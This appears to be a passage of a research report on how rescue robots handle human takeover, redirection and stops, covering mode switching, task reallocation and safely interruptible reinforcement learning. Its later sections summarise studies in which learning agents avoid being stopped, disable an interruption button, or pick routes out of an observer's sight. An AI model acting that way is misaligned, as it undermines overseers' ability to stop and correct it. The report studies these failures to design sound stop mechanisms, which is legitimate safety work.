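| Real robot | Nobody (teleoperation only) | 366 s | 0 | 38.9 |
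| Real robot | Operator | 328 s | 9.1 | 25.9 |
| Real robot | Operator and switcher | 350 s | 15.1 | 29.9 |

The simulation showed a clear improvement with mixed initiative, but practice could explain much of it. The same people had done the operator-only runs seven months earlier, so they had more practice by the time they tried the switcher. The switcher also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 mode changes in an average mixed-initiative run, and none for four of the participants.

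The real-robot experiment varied the order of the conditions to avoid this problem, and the advantage disappeared. Operators finished about 10 percent faster when they could change the mode themselves than with teleoperation alone, which is decent evidence for letting operators choose when to take over and hand back control. With the switcher added, the time fell between the two and was not statistically significantly different from either. Collisions were too rare to compare. The averages work out to a total, across all 12 people, of three collisions in teleoperation and one in each of the other conditions.

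Chiou and colleagues blame what they call a conflict for control. For example, some operators drove the robot up to a hazard sign to read it. The switcher measured performance only against the original goal in the middle of the room, so it registered a drop and put the robot back into autonomous mode. The operator then took control again, and the mode went back and forth. The switcher already waited a couple of seconds after each change, but the conflicts lasted longer.

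Runs in which the switcher intervened more took longer, with a correlation of 0.68. Either the interventions slowed people down, or the switcher intervened more for people who were already struggling. Some participants said the switcher was intrusive and kept them from driving freely.

### Reducing the conflict

Later researchers have tried to give the switcher more information about what the operator is doing. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) added estimates of the operator's attention and intended destination. In a simulated test with 13 people, conflicts fell from an average of 9.92 to 4.77 per person. The paper also reports fewer collisions, but the printed p-value, 0.23, is not statistically significant. It may be a misprint for 0.023.

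*Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems* (Ramesh, Braun and colleagues, 2023) tested a switcher that looks ahead instead of waiting for performance to drop. It divides the route into stretches and accounts for the hazards in each one, such as uneven ground or laser noise. It then picks the mode with the highest expected "robot health", a score for how well the robot is functioning. In a simulation with usable data from 14 participants, it led to fewer conflicts than Chiou's switcher and a better user experience. Total time did not differ significantly.

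The comparison favours the newer switcher, because the researchers had programmed in the hazards on each stretch and took the health scores from earlier simulations. A robot entering a collapsed building would have to identify the hazards from its own sensor data. The researchers counted a conflict only when a participant announced one or overrode the switcher within two seconds, so they may have missed slower disagreements like those Chiou and colleagues saw.

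*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives a rule for when a robot should hand control to a person. Reduced to single numbers, the robot keeps control while P < H/p, where P is the extra future penalty for leaving the robot in charge, H is a penalty that the designer sets, and p measures how inclined the operator is to override. If H is 10, the robot hands over control when P reaches 20 for an alert operator (p = 0.5) and 100 for a tired one (p = 0.1).

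This plausibly describes what people do, since a tired or overly trusting operator leaves a robot alone for longer. But it would be a poor safety rule on its own, because the robot would be in a much worse situation by the time the less alert operator took control. On a rubble pile, it would often be better for the robot to enter a safe state first and then ask for a driver.

Giving the software more control over the mode may also leave people less prepared to drive. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) found that people in a simulated office worked more efficiently and with less effort when the robot decided when to change modes, but were less aware of the situation than when they decided themselves. An office is much easier to understand than a collapsed building, so the loss of awareness could matter more in rescue work.

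### Knowing which mode the robot is in

Mode confusion, a separate problem from conflict, happens when the operator thinks the robot is in one mode but it is in another. Holly Yanco, Jill Drury and Jean Scholtz observed it at early rescue-robot competitions. With a robot like Idaho's, an operator who wrongly believed it was in safe mode might drive it at a wall and expect it to stop. The opposite mistake is less dangerous but can waste minutes, because a robot that safe mode has stopped looks a lot like one that has broken down.

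It helps to show the operator why the robot isn't moving. The Idaho interface marked blockages with red ovals, drew arcs at the wheels when something resisted them, and showed the robot's suggestions and requests for help in a text box. Chiou's interface displayed the current mode beside the video. When the switcher changed the mode, an alarm sounded, a synthetic voice named the new mode and a notice appeared on the screen. Hector UI shows the supervisor the robot's planned path and the status of each task.

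*Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (2026) proposes displays that overlay the robot's plans on the operator's view of the real space. The displays would show whether the robot is acting autonomously, waiting for approval, following a person's constraint or holding back for safety. They would also show how a new command would change the robot's plan.

Better displays can't resolve a conflict over control, however, because an operator may know that the robot has just resumed driving autonomously and still want it to stop doing so.

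### Handing control back

Researchers have studied handing control back to the robot much less than taking it. The robot's plan dates from before the takeover, and the operator may have changed almost everything the plan depends on, so handing back control can be harder than pressing a button.

The robot needs an accurate estimate of its position before it drives itself again. It should keep tracking its position while a person drives, but the estimate may be wrong if its tracks slipped on rubble or somebody picked it up to free it. The robot should therefore compare its sensor readings with its map before it moves. If the two don't match, it should prompt the operator to confirm its position on the map, because a robot that is a metre off may plan a path through a casualty's legs.

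Next, the robot needs a record of what the operator did. Suppose the operator drove it into a side room, found the room empty and left. The robot's map may show that it has been there, but not that a person has searched the room, so the robot may go back and search it again. The operator could tap once to mark the room as searched. The robot should also record changes to the site, such as a door the operator pushed open or a passage that is now blocked.

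The robot then has to check whether its plan is still valid. The conflicts in Chiou's experiment arose partly because the switcher kept an old goal after the operator had chosen a new one. Before it resumes driving itself, the robot should therefore ask the operator whether to continue to the old goal, take a new one or wait. Even if the goal is unchanged, it should plan a new route from its current position. Otherwise it may drive back to the point where the operator took over and repeat the manoeuvre that caused the problem. It also needs to check that it has enough battery left.

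An operator might switch off guarded motion to push a door open, then hand the robot back without switching it on again. Protections should therefore turn back on automatically at handback, but a lowered speed limit should stay in place until somebody raises it. The operator should also review any ground whose difficulty rating they changed by hand, because the robot will now rely on those ratings without anyone steering.

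The robot should start moving only after these steps, slowly at first, and with a light or sound to warn people nearby. The operator should see the route before the robot sets off. The whole handback might take ten seconds, which is tolerable if handbacks are rare. Chiou's real-robot experiment had nine mode changes per run. About half of those would be handbacks, so they would take about 45 seconds of a five-and-a-half-minute run. If the operator has driven the robot only a few metres, it could reasonably skip the questions and keep the automatic checks.

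A robot can avoid some full transfers of control by asking a person for a single decision. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a system for teams of exploring robots in which a robot can suspend its mission while it waits for a person to pick a measurement position. The person does not have to drive it there. A rescue robot could do the same when it needs somebody to judge whether a shape is a casualty. It would have to wait somewhere out of the way, because an answer might take minutes.

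### When should a robot refuse an order?

One way to resolve these conflicts is to always let the human override the robot. People are responsible for the robot, and they often have information it lacks, such as that the obstacle ahead is only a hanging cable. A robot that can override its operator can also trap people, for instance by blocking an exit despite a command to move because dust has covered its sensors.

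A remote operator may have less information than the robot about the robot's immediate surroundings, because the camera may be pointing away from the direction of travel or the picture may be late. Bruemmer and colleagues argue that the robot often judges its local surroundings better than a distant person can. Their robot could refuse commands it calculated would threaten itself or its environment, but the operator could override its refusals and set how much initiative it took.

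Much of the disagreement goes away if orders to stop and orders to move have different rules. The robot should obey a person's order to stop, choosing the safest way to do it. An order to move can cause harm that a later order can't undo, so the robot has good reason to check it first. If it detects a ledge, it should stop, show the operator what it has detected and ask for confirmation. The operator should confirm with a separate, deliberate action rather than by pushing the joystick harder, and the confirmation should apply only to that movement.

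Asking the operator for help also has drawbacks. The 2026 review *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* describes rules for weighing the benefit of help against its drawbacks and deciding when missing information justifies a question. Suppose a question takes five seconds, and a fall would lose the robot's remaining 30 minutes of work. Counting only lost time, asking is worthwhile if the chance of a fall is above 5 in 1,800, or 1 in 360. But a robot that asked at every 1-in-360 risk would ask 359 needless questions for each fall it prevented, and its operator would soon start confirming without looking. The robot should save its questions for stronger warnings and slow down for weaker ones.

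An order to drive towards a casualty is harder to handle, because getting a closer look at casualties is part of the robot's job and a flat refusal would be useless. The robot could instead drive to the edge of the stand-off distance and zoom in with its camera. If the operator needs it to go closer, a safety observer who can see both the robot and the casualty should confirm the order.

Such a refusal protects only the people the robot detects. Detectors often miss someone who is lying down or half buried, so an operator can't treat the robot's acceptance of a command to move as evidence that the way is clear. If dust blocks both the camera and the robot's other sensors, neither the operator nor the robot can tell whether the way is clear, and the robot should stay where it is until somebody on site can look.

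## How does a robot team reorganise its tasks when a person interrupts?

Redirecting one robot involves the rest of the team, because the robot may leave a task unfinished. Suppose a mission commander sends a ground robot from a half-searched basement to a stairwell where a search dog has alerted. Even if the robot obeys and travels safely, the search can end up worse off, because the other half of the basement still needs searching and the rest of the team may not know that.

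### What the order sets off

The robot first has to suspend its current task safely. If it is scanning an empty room, it can leave. If it is holding a door open for another robot, it should wait until that robot is through. If it is halfway up a staircase, it should get to a landing before it turns round.

Before an interrupted robot leaves its task, it should save the information another robot would need to continue. For a basement search, "50 percent done" is much less useful than a record of which half the robot searched, whether it heard anything, who ordered the search and whether anyone is waiting for the result.

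The team then assigns the urgent task, which may suit a different robot than the commander had in mind, and looks for a robot to cover the dropped task. Once the urgent task is done, the interrupted robot can resume its old task, leave it to the robot that took it over, or cancel it. As at a handback, it should check before resuming, because another robot may have finished the basement or rescuers may have decided that nobody can safely go down there.

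### Which robot should go?

In an invented example, three ground robots are searching a collapsed office block when a rescuer hears tapping. For each robot, the team adds its travel time to the possible survivor and the search time lost if it drops its current task.

| Robot | Time to reach the survivor | Cost of dropping its task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 s | 100 s | 140 s |
| B | 70 s | 20 s | 90 s |
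| C | 120 s | 10 s | 130 s |

Robot B goes because it has the lowest total, even though A is nearer. A might be near the end of a slow laser scan that it would have to restart if it left, while B has only just entered a corridor.

Someone now has to search B's corridor. If B spends two minutes with the survivor, it can't get back for 70 + 120 + 70 = 260 seconds. A is still scanning. C could reach the corridor in 50 seconds and would lose 10 seconds by dropping its own task, a total of 60. C therefore takes the corridor, and its old task goes back on the team's list. The team could keep swapping tasks indefinitely, so it needs a limit, such as a rule that a swap must save at least 30 seconds.

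The totals also count a second of the survivor's waiting as no worse than a second of lost search time, which is a value judgement. If the commander thinks the waiting is w times worse, A's total becomes 40w + 100 and B's becomes 70w + 20, so A is the better choice when w is above 80/30, or about 2.7. That doesn't seem high for someone who may be bleeding. Software can calculate the totals, but a person should choose w, preferably before the mission.

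### Halting one task for another

Behaviour trees, which Yang and Parasuraman used to rank a robot's needs, are also a common way to interrupt a robot. The software runs through the tree many times a second, and on each pass, or tick, a branch returns success, failure or running. Selectors are the parts of the tree that try options in order.

Suppose a selector has three branches: avoid a collision, carry out an urgent order, and search. Normally there is no danger and no order, so the first two branches fail and the robot searches. When an order arrives, the second branch returns "running" and the selector halts the search. At ten ticks a second, this happens within a tenth of a second, although the robot takes longer to stop and turn.

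This works only if the selector starts again from the first branch at every tick. Some selectors have memory and return directly to the branch that was running. This reduces computation and stops the robot from switching back and forth between tasks, but the robot would finish searching the room before it responded to the order.

Halting a branch also usually resets it. If the task is "enter the room, scan it, report", a robot that has already scanned the room will go back and enter it again. To let the robot resume where it stopped, programmers have to store its progress outside the branch and add a check to each step for whether it has already been done. They also have to write a halt routine for every action, since stopping a wheel motor is simple but an arm holding something needs to put it down.

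In Yang and Parasuraman's proposed interruption mechanism, robots regroup when a new task arrives or a teammate's battery runs out, with branches for negotiating and agreeing on a plan. The team needs this negotiation because the interruption itself halts the task within only one robot. If a person sent a robot from the basement to a stairwell, for example, the robot would go, but without negotiation no teammate would take over the basement.

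### Planners that accept new goals

A behaviour tree contains only responses that someone wrote in advance, whereas a planner works out a new sequence of actions from a list of goals, so a person can interrupt it by changing the list. *Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot* (Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, 2010) reports a test of this on a real robot in a mock rescue.

In one scenario, a robot had to reach the end of a hallway by a deadline. Partway through, the team learned that there might be injured people in rooms off the hallway, and the robot also had to report where they were. Most planners can't handle this, because they assume that the objects listed at the start are the only ones that exist, and the robot had no rooms on its list. The researchers therefore let a person set a goal for things the robot had yet to find. The robot was to look for people in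 every room, and it would earn 100 points for reporting each injured one. *Planning for human-robot teaming in open worlds*, an article on the same approach, treats this as a kind of conditional goal. Whenever the robot detected a doorway, the software added a room and a possible casualty to the problem, and the planner started again.

Goals could be hard (compulsory) or soft (optional). The planner searched for the plan with the highest net benefit, which is the total reward for the goals it achieves minus the total cost of its actions. It could skip a soft goal if achieving it would add more cost than reward.

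The researchers ran the robot 16 times, with a short or long deadline, with and without action costs, with and without a reward for reporting casualties, and with reporting as a hard or soft goal. Coloured boxes stood in for people, and the only "casualty" was in the first of three rooms. With the short deadline, the robot had time to search only that room. If reporting was a soft goal with a reward, the robot reported the casualty and drove on to the end of the hallway. In all four short-deadline runs where reporting was a hard goal, it also reported the casualty, but the planner then could not find a plan that met every hard goal.

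A commander who marks every order as compulsory could cause the same failure. It would be safer to reserve hard goals for a few things, such as leaving before a building is demolished, and make everything else a soft goal with a reward. The opposite mistake also occurred in the tests, where the robot drove past every room when reporting was a soft goal with no reward.

When the robot detects something that calls for a new plan, the system discards the old plan rather than suspending it. The system keeps the goals, so the robot may return to an unfinished search if it is still worth doing. But the system can lose details that were only in the plan, such as an arrangement to meet another robot at the stairs. *Planning for Agents with Changing Goals* describes a version better suited to teams, in which the new planning problem includes the status and commitments of the current plan.

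### Auctions, and what CSIRO's robots did

A single planner for the whole team needs to receive data from every robot, which is difficult inside a collapsed building. In an auction, each robot calculates how well it could do a task and broadcasts the result as a bid, and the robot with the best bid takes the task. Robots that can communicate with each other can hold an auction even if none of them can communicate with the base.

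The best-documented field example comes from CSIRO Data61, part of Australia's national science agency. It entered DARPA's Subterranean Challenge with the drone company Emesent and the Georgia Institute of Technology. The team tied for the top score in the September 2021 final and placed second on a tie-break. *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's system. In the final prize run, one human supervisor directed two Spot robots and two tracked robots that carried drones.

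Each ground robot keeps a short queue of tasks. The value of all the queues together is

S = Σ λ^τ × c

where c is the reward for a task, τ is the time until the robot expects to finish it, and λ is a number below 1 that shrinks the reward as the wait grows. A robot considers each available task in every position in its queue and bids on the one that would add the most value. If its queue is full, it can drop the last task to make room.

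Most of the tasks are to explore frontiers, the boundaries between ground known to be passable and unknown space. The developers tried giving bigger rewards for frontiers that might reveal more space, but robots then abandoned narrow doorways for open areas, and the doorways mattered in this contest. They gave every exploration task the same reward instead, so the choice depended on how hard each frontier was to reach. They also penalised robots for sharing a route back to base, which spread the robots out.

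The supervisor could change the outcome by assigning or cancelling a task directly with a marker on the map, or by drawing a priority region, which made the tasks in it more or less attractive. A region could be a shape on the map or everything beyond a certain junction. Kottege and colleagues found the junction-based regions particularly valuable, because the supervisor could prioritise a passage before anyone knew how long it was or where it went.

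Some invented numbers show how a robot weighs a priority region against distance. Suppose λ is 0.99 per second and every task has a reward of 1. A task the robot can finish in 40 seconds is worth 0.99^40 ≈ 0.67, and one that takes 120 seconds is worth about 0.30. To make the robot do the second task first, the supervisor has to raise its reward above about 2.2. A priority region only influences the robot's choice, so a supervisor who needs a robot at the stairwell immediately should use a direct assignment.

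Kottege and colleagues recorded how each ground robot spent its time during the prize run. The table leaves out the 1 to 2 percent that the tracked robots spent on commands to place radio relays.

| Robot | Ordinary bidding | Priority region | Direct assignment | Waypoints | Teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat (tracked) | 65.9% | 0% | 4.1% | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| Bear (tracked) | 12.5% | 0.2% | 15.2% | 54.1% | 16.7% |
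| Bluey (Spot) | 14.1% | 31.3% | 41.5% | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Bingo (Spot) | 10.5% | 72.9% | 0% | 15.3% | 1.3% |

The supervisor often used a waypoint to get a robot into the right area, then let it explore with or without a priority. Bear's figures differ because it ended up the only working robot in radio range. The supervisor steered it with waypoints and then, as time ran out, by hand.

The system is especially good at covering exploration that a robot has dropped. The ground robots share their maps, so if the supervisor pulls one away from a junction, the unexplored branch stays on everyone's map as a frontier. The frontier marks where to continue, so the departing robot has to save little else. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* confirms that any robot can continue another's unfinished exploration. Other tasks are harder to pass on. If a robot leaves while a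 medic is using it to talk to a trapped person, the map won't show what they said. The drones used a separate exploration system, and their data didn't feed into the ground robots' shared map of passable terrain.

Robots need accurate travel times to bid well on tasks. Straight-line distance can be misleading, because two places on either side of a wall may be minutes apart on the ground. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) groups tasks by the length of the actual route before robots bid on them. In a simulation with 25 delivery and inspection tasks, robots using this method took 562 steps in total, compared with 954 for the standard version of the bidding method that CSIRO's system uses. The two methods differ in several ways, so the use of route lengths may account for only part of the reduction.

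### Orders in plain language

Drawing a region on a map takes a free hand and some training, so a commander would probably rather say "check the stairwell first". Since 2025, several research groups have used large language models to turn such orders into task changes. The system in *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025) lets a person give new tasks to a team of ground robots and drones this way during a mission.

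Li and colleagues use the language model only to interpret instructions. It classifies each one as a new task, an obstacle report or a change of priority, extracts details such as the location, and prompts the person for anything missing. Conventional software then updates the map and reassigns the tasks. In simulation, adding a task took about five seconds from instruction to new plan. Busy robots normally carried on with their current tasks, and the new task went into the next round of bidding, so a survivor might wait longer than five seconds for a robot to set off. In one demonstration, however, a ground robot switched at once to a more distant task that only ground robots could do.

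A five-second delay is acceptable when redirecting a robot but far too long when stopping one, because CSIRO's tracked robots move at 1.2 metres per second and would travel 6 metres in that time.

*Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model more to do. Its simulated robot team searches a town during a fire and escorts people to safety. The model lists the tasks and decides how many robots should search continuously without further instructions. A separate program assigns the remaining tasks to ground robots by travel time. The team rescued 98 percent of the people, compared with 89 percent for the best rival system. Each run had about 14 groups of one to four people, so the difference is roughly three people, and the averages come from only five runs.

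Another competing model rescued just 32.5 percent. It kept sending its fast drones to urgent escort tasks, and left no robots searching because they had already seen every area once. When Mendoza and colleagues' model was given the time since robots had last checked each area, it sent all three drones back to search and found a group that it otherwise missed.

Mendoza and colleagues based that rival on the system in *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025). They rebuilt it for their simulator without its chat interface or its ability to judge which observations matter, so the low score is not a fair measure of the original. The original has run on real robots, where it reassigned roles after unexpected events and asked a person for help with tasks the robots could not do.

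Mendoza and colleagues did not have anyone interrupt the robots during a mission, and they leave changes made by people for later work. Each step of their simulation also represents 100 seconds, so the results reveal little about how a team copes with an order that needs action within ten seconds.

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) reports a lower workload for operators who directed a swarm through a language model. The swarm covered 96.2 percent of the search area, compared with 94.8 percent for the next best method, but that difference is smaller than the variation between runs. In *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025), a language model that planned while the robots worked failed every attempt at a rescue task in which robots had to carry something together. It gave sensible orders for the search but could not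 synchronise the robots during the carry. Two methods that built language into the robots' own controllers completed 60 percent of the tasks under a strict time limit.

So it seems best to let a language model interpret the order and leave the timing to other software. The model can still misinterpret the order in ways that automatic checks don't catch. Mendoza and colleagues' software rejects a task that names a place missing from the map, but it would accept the wrong stairwell if that stairwell is on the map. The system should repeat the order back to the commander before a robot leaves, particularly if the commander is shouting over a power saw.

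### When the radio drops out

If a robot loses contact during a reassignment, the base can't tell whether the robot received the order. The robot can send a confirmation, but that may get lost too, and so may a confirmation of the confirmation. No exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree. The team therefore has to risk either sending a second robot that isn't needed or leaving the task undone.

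In a search, it is usually better to send the second robot. One way is to give each assignment an expiry time. A robot renews its claim while it is in contact, and if it stops renewing, the others can bid on the task. CSIRO's preliminary rounds show why this matters. In the first, Bluey went out of range and fell on train tracks within ten minutes, and the supervisor found out only late in the half-hour run, when another robot picked up its data. In the second, Bingo fell on the tracks after about eight minutes, and the team did not recover its data during the run.

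Before Bluey went out of range again during the prize run, the supervisor lowered the priority of the area leading to the tracks. Bluey then lost contact, climbed a flight of stairs, explored a subway platform, came down the other side and reconnected about 30 minutes into the run. The supervisor could not have redirected it for much of that time, but the earlier instruction kept it away from the place where both Spots had fallen. Before a robot loses contact, it is worth telling it what to avoid and when to come back.

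### When interruptions pile up

Frequent interruptions can keep a team busy without letting it finish anything. Suppose a search takes five minutes, a new order arrives every 90 seconds, and the robot loses 60 seconds each time it leaves the search and returns. It then searches for only 30 seconds between orders, so the search takes 15 minutes, or never finishes if the robot has to start again each time.

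A planner can get stuck in the same way. Talamadupula and colleagues' system stops the planner whenever new information arrives, even mid-calculation. If updates came faster than the planner could finish, the robot would never get a new plan.

Mendoza and colleagues prevent pointless swaps by adding a switching penalty, so that a task moves to another robot only if the gain is more than marginal. The penalty has to be small compared with the gain from responding to a real emergency. A team could also raise a task's priority the longer it waits, so that a steady supply of moderately urgent orders doesn't leave the basement half-searched all day.

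### When two people give different orders

A commander might send a robot to the stairwell, and a rescuer might send it to the basement a minute later. If the robot always follows the latest order, it turns round and the commander may not notice. Radio delays make this worse because an old order can arrive after a newer one, so every order needs a number or a time that shows which was issued last.

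The contest allowed only one supervisor, so CSIRO's system provides no evidence on how robots handle conflicting orders from different people. Talamadupula and colleagues' robot can pursue several goals at once, and when two goals need the same part of the robot, the higher-priority goal gets it. This rule resolves conflicts when the goals' relative importance is already clear, but not when two people each mark their own order as urgent.

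There seems to be no published test of how rescue robots should handle conflicting orders from two people. NIFTi's most effective teams sent their radio traffic through the commander, which suggests that only one person should be able to redirect a robot, though others can request a change. Anyone should still be able to stop the robot, and a stop should override both orders. If a second order gets through, the robot should show both people that their orders conflict and continue with the first if that is safe.

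### When the robot was doing more than it seemed

A robot that is relaying radio signals may be standing still with an empty queue. An auction that counts only queued tasks would favour sending that robot, and every robot beyond it may lose contact when it moves.

The remedy is to include the time needed to replace a relay when calculating the delay from dropping a task. In the three-robot example, suppose B is also relaying signals for A, and replacing that link would take 60 seconds. B's total rises from 90 to 150 seconds, so C, with a total of 130 seconds, should go instead. The team can calculate this only if its software records which robots depend on which.

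Coordinated Robotics, a team in the Subterranean Challenge, relied almost completely on relays. According to Kottege and colleagues, the team drove a robot in until its video began to fail, backed it up into good coverage and left it there, then drove the next one past it. Recalling a robot from the middle of such a chain could cut off all the robots ahead of it.

A robot that leaves small radio relays on the ground is free to go elsewhere. CSIRO's tracked robots carried such relays, and the developers wrote software to place them automatically when the signal weakened. The developers did not use this software in the contest because a badly placed relay could make a narrow tunnel impassable, so the supervisor had to decide where each one went. A robot can also block a route. During the prize run, Rat came off its tracks in a tunnel. When the supervisor later tried to send Bear to a distant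 cavern, a moving obstacle had closed one passage and Rat was stuck in the only alternative.

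## Do interruptions change how a learning robot behaves afterwards?

Stopping, taking over or redirecting a robot can change its later behaviour in two ways. During training, a robot rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to avoid places where it is often stopped or people around whom this happens. During a mission, a fully trained robot may steer badly after an override because its memory of the last few seconds comes from someone else's driving.

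### Learning to avoid the stop button

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring more reward. A robot rewarded for each room it searches gets no reward while it stands still after an emergency stop. If it keeps learning, it may start to stay away from the safety observer because doing so brings more reward.

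*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for going out to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owners still want the boxes brought in.

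Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- **The trigger, I**, is 1 if the situation calls for an interruption, for example because an observer has pressed the button, and 0 if it doesn't. Values in between are also possible.
- **The interruption policy, π_INT**, specifies what the robot does while interrupted, such as standing still.
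- **The probability, θ**, is the chance that the robot follows the interruption policy once the trigger is 1.

If π is the robot's own policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, the chance that it actually takes action a is

θI × π_INT(a) + (1 − θI) × π(a)

A robot is safely interruptible if interruptions do not bias what it comes to prefer. It obeys the stops but otherwise acts as if nobody will stop it again. Formally, a policy π is safely interruptible if, for any trigger and any interruption policy, θ (the probability that a triggered interruption takes effect) can rise towards 1 over time in such a way that π ends up choosing as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions.

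In the proofs, θ can start below 1 because a robot that always stopped in the same place might never learn what lies beyond it. One allowed schedule is θ = 1 − 1/log t, where t is the number of decisions the robot has made. After a million decisions, the robot would still ignore about 7 percent of stop commands. The proofs still hold because they concern long-run behaviour, but an emergency stop has to work every time. Developers would have to provide the missing experience another way, such as in simulation.

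### A short route past rescuers

Suppose a robot can take two routes to a search area. The short one gives a reward of 10 but passes rescuers, and half the time a safety observer stops the robot there, which ends the trip with a reward of 0. The long one gives a reward of 8, and nobody stops the robot there.

Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, keeps a value Q for each action in each situation and updates it after every step:

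new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (r + γ × highest Q in the next situation)

Here r is the reward just received, α sets how fast the robot learns, and γ sets how much later rewards count (1 in this example). When the robot reaches the rescuers, it can drive on, which is worth 10, or stand still, which is worth 0. A stop forces it to stand still. But the formula uses only the value of the best action at that point, so the robot values the short route at 10 and keeps choosing it.

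A similar method called Sarsa uses the Q-value of the action the robot actually takes next. Half the time that action is standing still, so the short route is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the robot switches to the long one. It would switch whenever the observer stopped it on more than 20 percent of trips.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if, among other conditions, the robot keeps trying every action in every situation. Sarsa is not, because it learns the value of the policy the robot follows, including any stops. They also showed that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, in which the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the stop forced on it.

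While the stops continue, the unbiased robot averages 5 per trip on the short route, though it could earn 8 on the long one.

The result also depends on how programmers record a stop. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, note that Q-learning does adapt to interventions recorded as part of the environment. If the robot is logged as having chosen "drive on" and received a reward of 0, Q-learning will also value the short route at 5.

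Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, found that interruptions could affect what a robot learned in a simulated warehouse. The robot had to go through a corridor where, half the time, it was held in place to protect workers. It could also take a detour to a button that disabled the interruptions. After a million training steps, a program that learned from its own current policy used the button. A variant of Q-learning ignored it, but only because the researchers had changed the program to learn from the action the robot carried out, not the one it had proposed.

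### Should a stop count as a warning?

A rescue team might prefer the biased robot, because the observer presumably has a reason to stop a robot near rescuers. The unbiased robot will keep driving up to them until somebody stops it again.

Some researchers deliberately teach robots to learn from such interventions. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) had a person follow a small wheeled robot along 17.4 km of pavement and take over when it hit something or headed for the street or a driveway. The person took over 1,926 times, or about every nine metres. The software learned to predict which steering commands would lead to a takeover, and then avoided them. It drove better than two other learning methods. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm by penalising the steps just before each human intervention, the last step most heavily. This made training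 substantially more efficient.

But people also intervene when there is no danger. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot and found that they tended to step in when its progress stalled, and that their corrections were often poor. *GAINS* (2026) adds that intervention signals are often late and inconsistent, so a robot may attribute them to the wrong action. On rubble, an observer might stop a robot so that rescuers can listen for tapping, and if the robot learned to avoid that spot, it could stay away from a survivor.

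Worse, the biased robot learns to avoid being stopped rather than to avoid danger. Suppose a third route is also worth 10 and passes the same rescuers, but out of the observer's sight. Nobody stops the robot there, so it values this route at 10 and takes it. The rescuers are still at risk, and the observer can't see the robot to stop it.

Including the danger in the reward would be better. If the robot loses 4 points for passing close to people, whether or not anyone stops it, both routes past the rescuers are worth 6 and even the unbiased robot takes the long route. This works only if the robot detects the people, and a human stop is most informative when the robot fails to detect them. Observers should therefore record why they stopped the robot, so that developers can decide which stops to turn into penalties before they retrain it.

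### When several robots learn together

A robot can also learn from interruptions to its teammates. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives a hypothetical example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam can't slow down safely for snow.

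When robots learn together, they keep changing each other's best choices, so the researchers replaced Orseau and Armstrong's definition. The new definition requires that the robots keep exploring and that what each robot learns from a given step does not depend on how likely interruptions are. The researchers proved that Q-learning meets both conditions if every robot observes what all the others do. It does not meet them if each robot tracks only its own actions, because a robot then can't tell a teammate's interruption from chance.

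Their remedy is to signal every robot whenever any member of the team is interrupted, so that they can all discard that step. In a collapsed building, the signal may not get through. Discarding steps can also distort what the robots learn if the interruption depends on the outcome. For example, if an observer stops a robot only when the floor starts to give way, discarding those steps removes the evidence that the floor is weak. The proof assumes that interruptions depend on the situation and the chosen actions, not on what happens next, so it does not cover such cases.

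### Carrying on in a simulated world

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) proposed hiding the interruption from the learning software. When someone presses the button, the software receives sensor data from a simulated copy of the site and continues its task there, while a person drives the real robot to safety.

They tested this on a small grid, where a robot earned 10 points for each step at its workplace and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A robot that faced ordinary interruptions during training learned to disable the button and scored 9,945 points per trial. With the simulated world, the robot left the button alone and scored the maximum of 9,967.

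Returning to the real world is the difficult part, because the robot loses reward if it is suddenly far from its work. Riedl and Harrison therefore let one copy of the software continue in the simulation while another copy, which cannot learn, drives the real robot back to where it can get the most reward. When they skipped this stage and slightly changed the layout and rewards, the robot always learned to disable the button.

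The method has not been proven to work in general, and it needs a simulation that the software cannot distinguish from reality. Such a simulation is easy to build for a grid but hard to build for a collapsed building, which the robot may be mapping for the first time and which may still be moving. The return stage is also risky for rescue work, because the place with the highest reward may be where an observer has just stopped the robot.

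### Do rescue robots learn during missions?

There seems to be no published case of a fielded rescue robot that changes its learned behaviour during a mission. At well-documented disasters, people mostly drove the ground robots by hand. CSIRO's robots updated their maps and bids throughout their contest run, but used rules the developers had written beforehand. Kahn and colleagues' pavement robot learned from takeovers, but between runs rather than during them.

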